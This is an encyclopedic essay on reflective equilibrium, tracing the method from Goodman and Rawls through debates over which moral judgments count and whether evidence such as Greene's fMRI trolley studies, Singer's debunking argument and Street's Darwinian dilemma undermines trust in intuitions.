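# Reflective equilibrium: adjusting moral principles and case judgments to each other

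## What reflective equilibrium is and where it came from

Reflective equilibrium is a method of moral reasoning in which a person revises general principles and judgments about particular cases against each other until they agree. The term also refers to the agreement itself. The American political philosopher John Rawls coined it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for a procedure that Nelson Goodman had earlier described in logic, and much of moral philosophy now proceeds in roughly this way. A principle here is a moral claim that covers more than one case and is used to explain people's judgments. A considered judgment is a moral judgment, about a case or a general matter, that someone makes under conditions that favour getting it right, such as being calm, well informed and without a stake in the answer.

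### One principle and three cases

Take the principle "always save the most lives". A runaway trolley is rolling towards five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. The principle requires throwing the switch, and most people who hear the story think that the bystander may throw it. ("May" is weaker than "must", but the two at least point the same way.)

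In the footbridge case, there is no switch. The bystander is standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a stranger heavy enough to stop the trolley. Pushing the stranger off the bridge would kill him and save the five. The principle requires the push because the numbers are the same as before, but most people judge the push to be wrong. In the transplant case, a surgeon has five patients who will each die without a new organ, and a healthy visitor is a match for all of them. Killing the visitor and sharing out the organs would again save five people and kill one, but hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may do it. Philippa Foot published the first trolley case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the footbridge and transplant cases their familiar form.

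A person who accepts the principle and also condemns the push and the killing holds beliefs that cannot all be true. They have to give up at least one, but logic doesn't determine which.

The person might revise the principle and hold that one should save the most lives, except by using someone's death as the means. This fits all three judgments. The man on the side track plays no part in the rescue, since the five would survive even if he had stayed at home, whereas the stranger's body and the visitor's organs are the means of saving the others. But the new principle is longer than the old one, and without some account of why using a person is worse than killing him as a side effect, it looks designed just to fit these judgments.

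Another option is to keep the original principle and revise the judgments. A defender of the principle can argue that we recoil from pushing someone off the footbridge because the push is physically violent, and that hands-on violence is a poor guide to what matters. In the transplant case, the defender can point out that a hospital that killed its visitors would soon lose both visitors and patients, so in any real hospital the killing would lead to more deaths overall. On this view, the judgment against the surgeon is sound in the real world and goes wrong only in a hypothetical case that rules out those consequences. This may satisfy some people, but anyone who still condemns the surgeon when the killing is certain to stay secret will need another explanation.

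The second reply changes the facts assumed about a case. This is possible because a principle yields a verdict on a case only when combined with beliefs about what would happen in it. Manuel Cordes illustrates this with an example from British law, summarised in *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025). The double jeopardy principle barred courts from re-examining a case. Once people knew what DNA testing could establish, the principle clashed with their convictions about particular cases, and it gave way although nobody's values need have changed.

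A less obvious way to resolve the conflict is to accept the principle "never kill one person to save others" and give up the judgment that the bystander may throw the switch, even though that judgment looked like a safe starting point. The principle already fits the footbridge and transplant cases. Thomson, who had long defended throwing the switch, argued in 2008 that the bystander may not do it. A later reconstruction, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, presents her argument as an exercise in the method.

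### Goodman on induction

The idea that principles and cases can correct each other in this way, and that doing so justifies both, comes from a problem outside ethics, that of justifying induction. Induction is inference from what we have observed to what we have not. For example, every emerald observed so far has been green, so we infer that the next one will be green. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no proof can show that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, and that citing induction's past success only uses induction again. Later philosophers kept looking for a guarantee that induction works.

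In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman argued that philosophers who wanted a justification of induction were asking for the wrong thing. He began with deduction, which nobody was worried about. We defend a deductive inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and Goodman thought those rules were right because they fit the inferences we actually make and, on inspection, stand by. We change a rule if it permits an inference we cannot accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. He granted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous. In his view, rules and inferences are justified by being brought into agreement with each other, and no further justification is available.

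He proposed the same treatment for induction. A crude rule might allow us to extend any regularity from observed cases to new ones. We could then infer that because one man in a room is a third son, the others probably are too. That inference is absurd, so the rule needs tightening. We also sometimes give up an inference to keep a rule. Many gamblers find it natural to infer that black is due after a long run of red, but we reject that inference because it breaks rules of probability that we have far better reason to keep.

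Goodman thought the line between justifying induction and carefully describing good inductive practice was much less sharp than philosophers had assumed. In *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, Mikhail (2011) interprets this as the idea Rawls wanted from Goodman. Applying it to ethics is riskier than it looks, because people who argue about justice often have less practice in common than people who argue about logic, who share nearly all of their inferential practice. It therefore matters a good deal in ethics whose practice sets the standard.

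### Rawls from 1951 to 1974

Rawls had been working on something similar before Goodman's book came out. His first published article, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), drew on his 1950 doctoral dissertation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he had turned away in the dissertation from the then influential project of analysing the meaning of moral words. In the article, Rawls asks whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between people's competing interests. He holds that the objectivity of ethics depends on the answer, not on whether values exist as objects of some special kind or on what causes people to judge as they do.

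Rawls's procedure begins with what he called competent judges: people of at least normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, listen to reasons, watch for their own biases and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He proposed collecting the judgments these people make under favourable conditions, then looking for an "explication", a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them consciously and consistently to the same verdicts, case by case. He did not assume that the judges themselves had these principles in mind.

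Rawls wanted a principle to do more than match considered judgments. Competent judges should also come to accept it after open discussion, and it should settle cases that had puzzled them, such as punishment, in a way they find reasonable. It should also sometimes override a considered judgment. People often blame others for character traits that those others could not have chosen to avoid. Rawls observed that when people are presented with the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such traits, they frequently keep the rule and withdraw the blame. He thought it desirable, though not essential, to be able to explain the earlier error too, for example by a false belief or a narrow bias.

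Rawls then proposed seven principles of justice and tested some of them against the settled judgment that the Inquisition's persecutions were wrong. The Inquisition defended the persecutions by arguing that heretics' teaching increased the number of the damned and so damaged other people's interest in salvation. One of Rawls's principles allows us to deny one person's claim for the sake of another's only when evidence gives us reason to expect substantial interference. No such evidence existed, so the principle condemns the persecutions.

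Brun and colleagues credit Goodman with proposing the method and Rawls with naming it. This is the usual account, but it somewhat understates Rawls's early contribution. In his 1951 article, Rawls had already compared testing moral principles to testing principles of inductive logic, and had allowed corrections in both directions. He treated the fit between principles and judgments as evidence that the principles are reasonable. Goodman added the bolder claim that justification consists in such agreement.

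*A Theory of Justice* named the idea and applied it to the principles for a society's main institutions. The book argues that the right principles are those that people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or religion. Rawls called this imagined choice the original position. To justify its conditions, he proposed that we describe the choice in terms that most people would find fair, see which principles result, and compare them with the convictions we are surest of, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Where they conflict, we either change the description of the choice or give up the conviction. Rawls called the result an equilibrium because principles and judgments coincide, and reflective because we know which principles our judgments conform to and where those principles come from. The equilibrium need not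 last, since a new case can upset it. A footnote refers the reader to Goodman.

Later in the book, Rawls reintroduces the idea with a comparison to grammar. Native speakers of English hear at once that "the big red house" is right and "the red big house" is wrong, but few could state the rule. A linguist tries to write down principles that sort sentences as a native speaker does, and these go far beyond any that speakers could state. Rawls suggests that our sense of justice is a similar capacity. We can tell just arrangements from unjust ones in an endless variety of cases, but the principles that would produce those judgments may be complicated and unfamiliar.

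The comparison with grammar explains why Rawls gave so much weight to ordinary judgments, since grammarians treat speakers' judgments as their data. It does less to explain why we should trust moral judgments, because a person can discover that her sense of justice is mistaken, which a competent speaker can hardly do with her native grammar. Rawls recognized this. He remarked that learning which principles lie behind our judgments may lead us to change the judgments, even when the principles fit them perfectly, and that this cannot happen in astronomy because the planets' orbits don't depend on what we think of the theory.

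Mikhail points out that the earlier passage is about justifying principles, while the one with the grammar comparison is about describing a mental capacity. He argues that these tasks are compatible, since the same principles might both describe our sense of justice and be the ones that rational people would choose. That seems right, but a description of our moral psychology cannot alone settle whether any actual principles do both.

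*The Independence of Moral Theory* (Rawls 1975), an address from 1974, made explicit the distinction between describing a moral outlook and endorsing it. A person acting as a moral theorist describes the structure of people's moral outlooks, including their own, but the same person also has a moral outlook, which they apply and may believe to be true. The address also introduced the labels "narrow" and "wide" for a contrast that *A Theory of Justice* had drawn without them. Narrow reflective equilibrium is agreement between a person's considered judgments and a set of principles, with little else consulted. Wide reflective equilibrium is agreement among judgments, principles and background theories, reached after weighing rival principles and the arguments for them. Norman Daniels later spelled out the background theories component.

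### A state, a method and a theory

By this point the term had several meanings. A seminar handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), distinguishes a state of a person's beliefs, a method for doing philosophy, and a theory of what justifies beliefs. Mikhail insists that Rawls defined only the state, and complains that Ronald Dworkin and others turned it into a method. Philosophers now generally use the term more broadly than Mikhail would like, but the distinction is worth keeping because the three don't always go together.

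Someone who has always judged by the number of lives saved may approve of both the push and the surgeon without a qualm. Her principle and her judgments already agree on these cases, so she is in something like reflective equilibrium, at least in its narrow form, though she has never used the method. Someone else may use the method conscientiously for a lifetime and never reach equilibrium, because new cases keep turning up. A philosopher can also recommend the method while rejecting the theory that agreement is what justifies moral beliefs, much as one can recommend proofreading without holding that a text is true once it is free of inconsistencies. According to Brun and colleagues, Claus Beisbart and Georg Brun defend the method and propose to detach it from coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they support one another.

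### Who uses it and who rejects it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reflective equilibrium the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, though philosophers use it far more often than they endorse it by name. Someone who proposes a principle, meets a counterexample and revises the principle is using it, and so is someone who keeps the principle and accepts the unwelcome verdict. *Rawls' Methodological Blueprint* (2015) describes the method, more than any particular view of justice, as Rawls's main legacy. Michael DePaul has called it "the only rational game in town" for moral theorists, and T. M. Scanlon has called it the only defensible method. It has also spread to logic and to theories of rationality.

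This popularity is partly due to how loosely the method can be defined. If revising a principle in light of an example is enough to count as using it, almost every moral philosopher qualifies. Scanlon himself noticed that the wide form, which considers every relevant argument for every possible view, risks becoming the truism that we should consider the arguments and decide on the merits.

Reflective equilibrium has fewer critics than supporters, but the criticism began early. R. M. Hare accused Rawls of intuitionism, meaning that his theory rests on judgments that merely strike one as true. Peter Singer accused him of relativism, and both charged him with subjectivism. O'Neil answered in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* that Rawls relies on judgments that competent judges share, and that any moral argument must appeal to consensus somewhere. Richard Brandt objected that the procedure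 only reshuffles the prejudices one started with, and others have found it circular. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that if moral claims are true or false independently of what we think, reaching reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify believing them. They were criticizing reflective equilibrium as a theory of justification, so one could accept their argument and still test principles against cases.

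## Which judgments go in

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls tested principles only against considered judgments, which must come from someone with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ability includes being reasonably well informed, opportunity includes not being frightened or upset, and desire includes having nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also excluded judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence.

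Rawls chose these conditions because they remove our usual excuses for bad judgments. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he compared considered judgments to the rulings of judges, umpires and referees, whose positions encourage impartiality. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) calls this kind of test a weak filter, because it removes judgments with obvious sources of error but doesn't require evidence that the rest are true. A strong filter would admit only judgments that we already have positive reason to believe.

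### Three verdicts on a hospital bed

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and gives it to the younger of two patients, and the older one dies. A visitor who saw the family receive the news is furious and judges that the doctors did wrong. He has no stake in the decision, but he is too upset to think clearly, so Rawls's filter excludes his judgment. If he still thinks the same a week later, after calming down, his judgment can go in.

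The hospital's director judges that the doctors acted rightly. She will lose her job if an inquiry finds otherwise, so her judgment stays out too. It may well be correct, and she probably knows more about the case than the visitor does, but she would be likely to defend the doctors whether or not they had acted rightly.

A newspaper reader in another city is calm and has no stake in the case. He judges that the doctors did wrong because he has read that the older patient had by far the better chance of recovery, but the reporter had mixed up the two patients. Whether his judgment goes in depends on what we count as part of ability. In Rawls's 1951 article, competent judges had to know the relevant facts, but Rechnitzer and Schmidt point out that he stopped mentioning competent judges explicitly from *A Theory of Justice* onwards. Carl Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006),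 excluded any judgment that rests on a factual or logical error. He gave this up in a 2017 chapter, *Reflective Equilibrium*, partly because people disagree about what counts as an error, and he thought it better to settle such disputes during the process, when the relevant theories are available.

The choice of policy makes little difference for the newspaper reader, because his verdict rests on the view that the bed should go to the patient with the better chance of recovery, and he can keep that view when the newspaper prints a correction. A false belief is harder to deal with when a whole society shares it, since nobody then knows which judgments to exclude.

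### General judgments, principles and intuitions

These verdicts all concern a single case, but Rawls allowed considered judgments at every level of generality. Brun (2013), in *Reflective Equilibrium Without Intuitions?*, sees no reason to exclude general judgments, such as that helping the needy is always good or that moral considerations outweigh merely economic ones. People are often surer of such general claims than of verdicts about particular cases.

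If judgments can be general, something other than generality must separate them from principles. Brun draws the distinction from Goodman's treatment of logic, where rules belong to a system and judgments belong to the people who make inferences. Likewise, a moral principle is part of a theory, while a judgment is something a particular person accepts, at least to some degree. "Helping the needy is always good" might be a principle in a theory that a philosopher is only trying out, and also a judgment her neighbour has held all his life. He may never have put it into words, since people can show what they accept by what they do and refuse to do.

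An intuition is a judgment that strikes someone as true without inference. Philosophers disagree about what else to include in the definition. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defines a moral intuition as a strong, immediate moral belief. Robert Audi adds that the person must adequately understand the claim. Michael Huemer thinks of an intuition as a state in which something seems true to a person, whether or not they believe it.

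Critics of reflective equilibrium often use "intuition" and "considered judgment" interchangeably, but a person can have either without the other. In Brun's example, a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on total well-being, may have the intuition that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong but reject that belief as unjustified. Someone else may adopt a principle about killing, work out what it implies for a case she has never considered, and come to accept the verdict. That verdict can then go into the next round of adjustment even though it never struck her as true on its own. *Reflective Equilibrium Without Intuitions?* adds in a note that people accept many things too weakly to count as believing them, so if intuitions are beliefs, these weakly accepted things are not intuitions either.

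Brun concludes that an attack on intuitions is not automatically an attack on reflective equilibrium. That seems right, but many of the judgments moral philosophers use, including those about trolley cases, look like intuitions. Evidence that intuitions are unreliable would not refute the method, but it would remove many of the judgments the method usually relies on.

### Whether to leave out hesitant judgments

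Rawls's confidence constraint, which admits only judgments we hold with confidence, has some practical appeal. Nobody can account for everything they half believe, and T. M. Scanlon accepts that our firmer judgments may be a good place to start. Joseph Raz objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that ignoring some of our moral judgments seems self-defeating if we are trying to describe our moral capacity. Being more likely to give up a hesitant judgment later is no reason to dismiss it at the start.

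Knight's 2006 article gives an example of two principles, P and Q, that apply to the same ten cases. A person is certain that Q is right about one case. In the other nine, she leans towards P's verdict without much confidence. (Knight has her lean towards P in all ten, but nine are enough.) If she discards her hesitant judgments, the only one left about these cases matches Q and not P, so Q is the better fit.

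Knight calls it bizarre to treat the nine leanings as though they didn't count at all. Suppose that certainty counts as 1 and a slight leaning as 0.2. P then scores 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 against Q's 1. If each leaning counts for only 0.1, Q wins by 1 to 0.9. Either result might be reasonable, depending on how strongly she leans. But under the confidence constraint every leaning counts for zero, so Q wins in both cases.

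Knight's 2017 chapter gives a political example. Someone firmly believes that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism. He also believes, less firmly, in a right to privacy, a limit on detention before trial and a right to a public trial. If he derives his principles from only the firm belief, they will allow almost any breach of civil rights that protects citizens, which probably doesn't reflect his views as a whole.

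In these examples, hesitant judgments matter because there are several of them. A single hesitant judgment can also be better than a confident one. Rechnitzer and Schmidt quote Sem de Maagt's observation that when people commonly regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who judged otherwise may well have been hesitant about it. It is natural to doubt yourself when everyone around you disagrees, whether or not you are right. Hesitation is therefore a poor sign of error in just those cases where a society has gone wrong. (Folke Tersman, as Brun and colleagues report, would also deny the status of considered judgment to anything that a person's peers dispute.)

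### Anger and self-interest

Rechnitzer and Schmidt make a similar objection to requiring calm. Anger can distort a judgment, but it can also make someone notice a wrong that a calm observer overlooks. They cite Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the concepts they need to describe what is happening to them. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, a woman might have been furious with her employer and unable to say what he had done wrong. If she had waited until she was calm, she might have talked herself out of believing that he had wronged her.

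Kelly and McGrath raise a problem for the condition about interests. A person of colour has a personal interest in the judgment that people of colour should not receive less consideration than others. On a strict reading of Rawls, she would have to leave it out of her deliberations, while a white person could include it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt think this reading is uncharitable, since she could ask herself whether she would accept the judgment if it didn't affect her. But they also doubt that she should have to pass this test before "I am being treated unfairly here" can count as relevant. If she holds the judgment only out of self-interest, comparing it with her other beliefs may reveal that, and she can't make the comparison if she has already excluded the judgment.

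The obvious worry is that the hospital director's judgment would now go in as well. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that when her judgment conflicts with other judgments, the fact that her job depends on it is still a reason to give it up. They would also weigh anger and hesitation during the process. If the director isn't honest enough to discount her own judgment, she would hardly have been honest enough to filter it out. The filter does save time, and Rechnitzer and Schmidt leave open whether it might be justified when people have to decide quickly.

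### Whether judgments need evidence first

Rawls's conditions put no limit on the content of a judgment, so a calm, disinterested and confident person could still accept something monstrous. Kelly and McGrath argue that even "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly" could count as a considered judgment and survive the process of adjustment. They would therefore admit only judgments that already have some justification, a requirement known as the epistemic constraint. Gerald Gaus similarly regards clearly unjustified beliefs as liabilities. But if some judgments are more reasonable than others before the process starts, something other than reflective equilibrium must make them so. Kelly and McGrath think moral philosophers should be investigating what that is.

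Most defenders of the method reply that the constraint settles in advance what the method is supposed to settle. Kenneth Walden argues that we can't fix the standards of success before thinking about the subject, and what counts as a justified moral belief is itself disputed. Knight adds that a demand for evidence would exclude too much. He is very sure that no fellow citizen should starve when it could be prevented. He can point out that a starving person suffers and eventually dies, but these facts alone are not evidence for the moral claim. If that meant leaving the judgment out, it is hard to see which moral judgments he could put in.

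Rechnitzer and Schmidt point out that a judgment in favor of random killing would have to hold up against rival principles, background theories and everything else the person believes, including any belief in human rights. They think it very unlikely to survive, but they cannot prove that it wouldn't, and they accept that if it did, it would be reasonable for that person to hold. Kelly and McGrath would regard this as a reason to reject the method. Their constraint may not help much in practice, because somebody has to decide which judgments are justified, and a person who sincerely believes in random killing will presumably think that this one is.

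Brun's own requirement is weaker. He holds that at least some judgments need "initial credibility", meaning some standing that doesn't depend on how well they fit with the rest. Drawing on work in formal epistemology, he suggests that this credibility can be very slight. A judgment can qualify if it is more probable given that someone accepts it than it would otherwise be, even if it remains improbable, for example if its probability rises from 10 to 15 per cent.

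### Letting everything in

David Lewis took the most permissive view. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls both our intuitions and our philosophical theories opinions, and says that "a reasonable goal for a philosopher is to bring them into equilibrium". He adds that we haven't reached a real equilibrium if our theories conflict with what we can't help thinking outside the philosophy room. This counts against any rule for excluding judgments, because a philosopher may still hold an excluded opinion when she stops theorizing.

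Two recent papers in *Synthese*, which Brun and colleagues summarise, also drop part of Rawls's filter. Michael W. Schmidt proposes a minimal definition of the method with four conditions. People must start from their current beliefs and the theories they think relevant, be prepared to revise any belief, consider the system of beliefs as a whole after searching as widely as possible, and choose the most plausible system they can find in the time available. The definition does not require people to start only from considered judgments. Schmidt allows that we might add that requirement for a particular subject such as ethics, but we would first have to justify it using the minimal method.

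Wibren van der Burg goes further. His version is based on pragmatism, a tradition that ties knowledge closely to action, and aims at right action, moral understanding and self-improvement. He opposes limiting the input to confident convictions and also wants to include people's comprehensive views, such as their religion or philosophy of life. He argues that convictions we exclude will still influence what we do, without our having examined them. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop the filter in ethics too, but they still require that someone accept a judgment at least slightly, if only as a working hypothesis, so that nobody has to deal with absurd judgments a critic has made up.

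These choices matter most for someone whose doubts are more accurate than his convictions. A man in the period de Maagt describes might be certain that homosexuality is a sin, yet begin to suspect that the two men living together next door are doing nothing wrong. The confidence constraint admits his conviction but not his suspicion, so he is likely to end up with a more consistent version of what he already thought. Under the epistemic constraint, the result depends on what he regards as justified, and he would probably say that scripture supports his conviction and nothing supports his suspicion. To apply the constraint correctly, he would already have to know which was right.

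Lewis and Schmidt would let him use both. Van der Burg would also have him examine the religious teaching behind his conviction. He may still give up the suspicion, since it starts out weaker, but it can now gain support from his other beliefs, such as that people who harm nobody should be free to live as they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone with far-right views feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in them and no clear idea of what they involve.

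The permissive view looks less attractive when someone's convictions are better than her doubts. A woman who has always been sure that torture is wrong reads about a bombing, becomes frightened and starts to wonder. Rawls would exclude her new doubt because she is both frightened and hesitant, while Lewis would let it in. No rule based only on confidence can help both her and the man with the neighbours. If they both follow Rechnitzer and Schmidt, they admit their doubts and then ask where those doubts came from. She then has a reason to distrust hers because it came from fear, but he has no such reason, since his came from watching how his neighbours live.

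## Whether moral intuitions can be trusted as evidence

The woman who began to have doubts about torture had a reason to distrust them, because they came from fear. Some philosophers make a similar complaint about a whole class of moral intuitions, including the common ones about the footbridge and the transplant. Theirs is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief loses support because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. In outline:

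1. A certain process causes people to make a moral judgment.
2. That process does not track moral truth, so it would lead people to the judgment whether or not the judgment was correct.
3. Therefore, the fact that people make the judgment gives no reason to believe it.

This doesn't show that the judgment is false. A clock that stopped at four may happen to be right, but you would need another clock to find out. The argument matters for reflective equilibrium because it challenges the credibility that judgments have at the start of the process. If it succeeds, a judgment fails even Brun's weak test of initial credibility. When people would accept a judgment whether or not it was true, learning that they accept it leaves a 10 per cent chance of its being true at 10 per cent.

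### The brain-imaging study

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) asked why most people accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the stranger, when it is hard to find a principle that justifies the difference. The ban on using someone's death as a means conflicts with most people's judgment about a variant in which the side track loops back to the main one. They still accept turning the trolley, even though doing so uses the man on the loop as a means. If he weren't there to stop the trolley, it would continue around the loop and kill the five anyway. Greene's team proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this response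 explains the different verdicts.

They tested the idea with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity in each part of the brain from the blood's oxygen level. In each of two experiments, nine undergraduates lay in a scanner, read 60 dilemmas and pressed a button to call the proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The researchers classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if one could reasonably expect the action to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm didn't come from deflecting an existing threat. The personal dilemmas included pushing the stranger, taking one person's organs to save five, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The "impersonal" ones included turning the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

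Personal dilemmas produced more activity than impersonal ones in areas that earlier studies had associated with emotion, and less in areas associated with working memory. In the second experiment, people who approved of a personal violation took 6.8 seconds on average to respond, and people who condemned one took 5.0. There was no comparable gap for impersonal dilemmas. Greene's team inferred that people who approved had to overcome an emotional response first, much as people are slow to say "green" when they see the word "red" in green ink. The team called their conclusion descriptive and did not claim to have shown that any judgment was right or wrong.

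Greene later defended a dual-process theory of moral judgment. According to this theory, automatic emotional responses drive the judgments typical of deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome, while more controlled reasoning drives those typical of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter (utilitarianism is one version). Greene, Nystrom and colleagues concluded in a larger follow-up, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, that both kinds of process play crucial roles and sometimes compete.

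### What happened to the findings

The response times were the weakest evidence. Berker (2009) pointed out in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that the researchers had compared the average response time for all "appropriate" answers with the average for all "inappropriate" ones, although the dilemmas were very different. In one, an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. Almost everyone rejects this immediately, and these quick rejections lower the average for "inappropriate" answers.

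Suppose ten people consider the footbridge case. Five approve of the push and five object, each taking 7 seconds. All ten then reject the architect's plan in 3 seconds each. Approvals average 7 seconds, and rejections average (5 × 7 + 10 × 3) ÷ 15, or about 4.3 seconds. Approval looks nearly three seconds slower, even though the people who approved of the push took exactly as long as those who objected.

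Greene's team later acknowledged finding no reliable difference once they left out cases like the architect's. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that it contradicted the prediction. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009), Greene replied that McGuire's team had confused his theory with his way of sorting dilemmas, and had ignored or dismissed more recent evidence.

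Some of that evidence suggests that emotion influences verdicts about the footbridge. In one experiment, people who had just watched a funny television clip were more likely to approve of the push than those who had watched a dull documentary, and the clip made no comparable difference to verdicts about turning the trolley. In another study, patients with damage to a brain region associated with emotion approved of personal violations more often than other people did. But critics observed that these patients also had damage to a region that Greene links with reasoning. Berker adds that people gave consequentialist answers more slowly while doing a demanding mental task, but no less often, although the theory predicts that they would also give them less often. And one of the areas associated with emotion was more active when people gave consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas.

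Greene's way of sorting dilemmas into personal and impersonal also turned out to be flawed. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. A bystander can push the tray and swing them clear, but the tray will hit and kill someone else. This is a personal dilemma by Greene's criteria, yet Kamm judges the push permissible. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the original dilemmas, a majority found a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of 22 impersonal ones. Greene has since conceded that his criteria do not work. Berker still thinks that something like the dual-process theory may be true, and it seems fair to grant the debunker the modest first premise that emotion has some influence on the common verdict about the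 footbridge.

### Singer's case against the footbridge intuition

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) uses Greene's results to argue that we should disregard the intuition against pushing the stranger. For most of our evolutionary history, people could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stick or stone. Singer thinks we evolved quick emotional responses to such violence. Nothing in our ancestors' lives resembled killing someone by throwing a railway switch, so the thought of doing it leaves us relatively calm. He argues that it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was available a million years ago and the other only in the last two centuries.

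If so, philosophers who look for a principle to separate the two cases are wasting their time. Singer thinks we should push the stranger for the same reason that we should throw the switch, which is that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. (He adds that we might still withhold praise from someone who was capable of the push, in case they did it again when it didn't save lives.)

Singer takes this to count against reflective equilibrium as well. He says Rawls treats moral judgments as a scientist treats observations. But a scientific theory has to explain the observations, whereas a moral theory has to determine what we ought to do, and it might do this best by rejecting all our ordinary judgments. He sees little point in designing a theory to match responses that evolved to suit our ancestors' circumstances. He accepts that wide reflective equilibrium could take this argument into account,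 but objects that a method that can accommodate so much is close to vacuous.

Singer can't reject every intuition, because utilitarianism needs at least a claim about what is good. He therefore proposes that "five deaths are worse than one" is a rational intuition, different in kind from the ones Greene studied. He compares it to an axiom of the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that from the point of view of the universe one individual's good matters no more than another's. Singer argues that natural selection would not have given us this idea, because caring about strangers merely as members of our species has no evolutionary advantage. His argument is an example of selective debunking, which discredits some moral judgments but not others.

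Singer's line between intuitions we can trust and those we can't is hard to draw where he wants it. *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics?* (2015) notes that his own famous argument for famine relief relies on a judgment about a case. A man walking past a drowning child ought to save her even if he gets his suit muddy, and Singer uses this to support a general duty to prevent bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. But a child in danger a few yards away is the kind of situation our ancestors would have faced. If an ancient emotional response discredits our judgment about the footbridge case, it ought to discredit this one too. Singer could reply that he would accept the general duty anyway and uses the child only to persuade other people, but they would then be accepting it because of an intuition he doesn't trust.

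### Which features matter

Berker rejects several quick ways of getting from Greene's findings to Singer's conclusion. One is to assume that emotion is less reliable than reasoning. This assumption needs an argument, since many philosophers think emotions help us notice what matters. Another is to call emotional responses "heuristics", or mental shortcuts, and infer that they are unreliable. Psychologists can show that a shortcut misleads people about probability because they can work out the right answer by other means, but in ethics the two sides disagree about what the right answer is.

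Berker thinks Singer and Greene have a better argument, which does not depend on any of this. They argue that intuitions against acts like the push respond to how personal the harm is, that this makes no moral difference, and that we should therefore disregard those intuitions. But the claim that it makes no moral difference is a moral judgment, which no brain scan could establish. Singer and Greene both admit this, and Singer says that Greene's data alone cannot prove any moral view right or wrong. Berker objects that once we make this judgment, we no longer need the scans. If people condemn an act because of something morally irrelevant, their verdict deserves no weight, whether they reached it by emotion or by calculation.

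Much then depends on how we describe the feature. Hardly anyone thinks it matters in itself whether a killer uses his bare hands or acts from a distance. It is less obvious that starting a new threat to someone is no worse than redirecting an existing one. Berker accuses Greene of using the distinction between new and redirected threats to sort the dilemmas, but the distinction between killing up close and from a distance to argue that the difference is irrelevant. A deontologist can also make the same kind of argument against consequentialist intuitions, saying that they ignore something that does matter, such as the fact that a benefit to five people does not compensate the one who dies. Her opponent will disagree, so the argument leaves their dispute unresolved.

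This is a strong objection to relying on brain scans, but other experiments could still be useful. A person may sincerely believe that he condemns the push because it uses the stranger as a means. If an experiment shows that he is responding to physical contact, he learns something he couldn't easily have discovered by reflection, and he may already agree that contact is morally irrelevant. Berker himself allows that neuroscience can give us hints about which features to look for.

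In a later study, Greene and other colleagues claimed to have found the relevant feature. They reported that people object to cases like the footbridge when the agent intends the harm and uses the force of his own muscles to inflict it. Berker replies that they should have tested cases where the agent threatens the stranger with a knife or tricks him into stepping backwards off the bridge. Participants who doubted that the push would save the five were also more likely to condemn it, so some of them may have been condemning a killing that might save nobody, which a consequentialist could condemn too.

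### Street's argument against moral realism

Singer discredits only some intuitions, but evolution may have shaped the others as well. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. Parents who thought they had reason to look after their children tended to leave more descendants than other parents, whether or not they were right. Her target is realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of our attitudes. Realists must explain how these truths relate to the evolutionary influences on our judgments.

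If the realist says there is no relation between natural selection and the truth about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us to that truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides push the boat. The realist might say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation. We can explain why parents came to value their children by saying that it led them to keep the children alive, without adding that the judgment was true.

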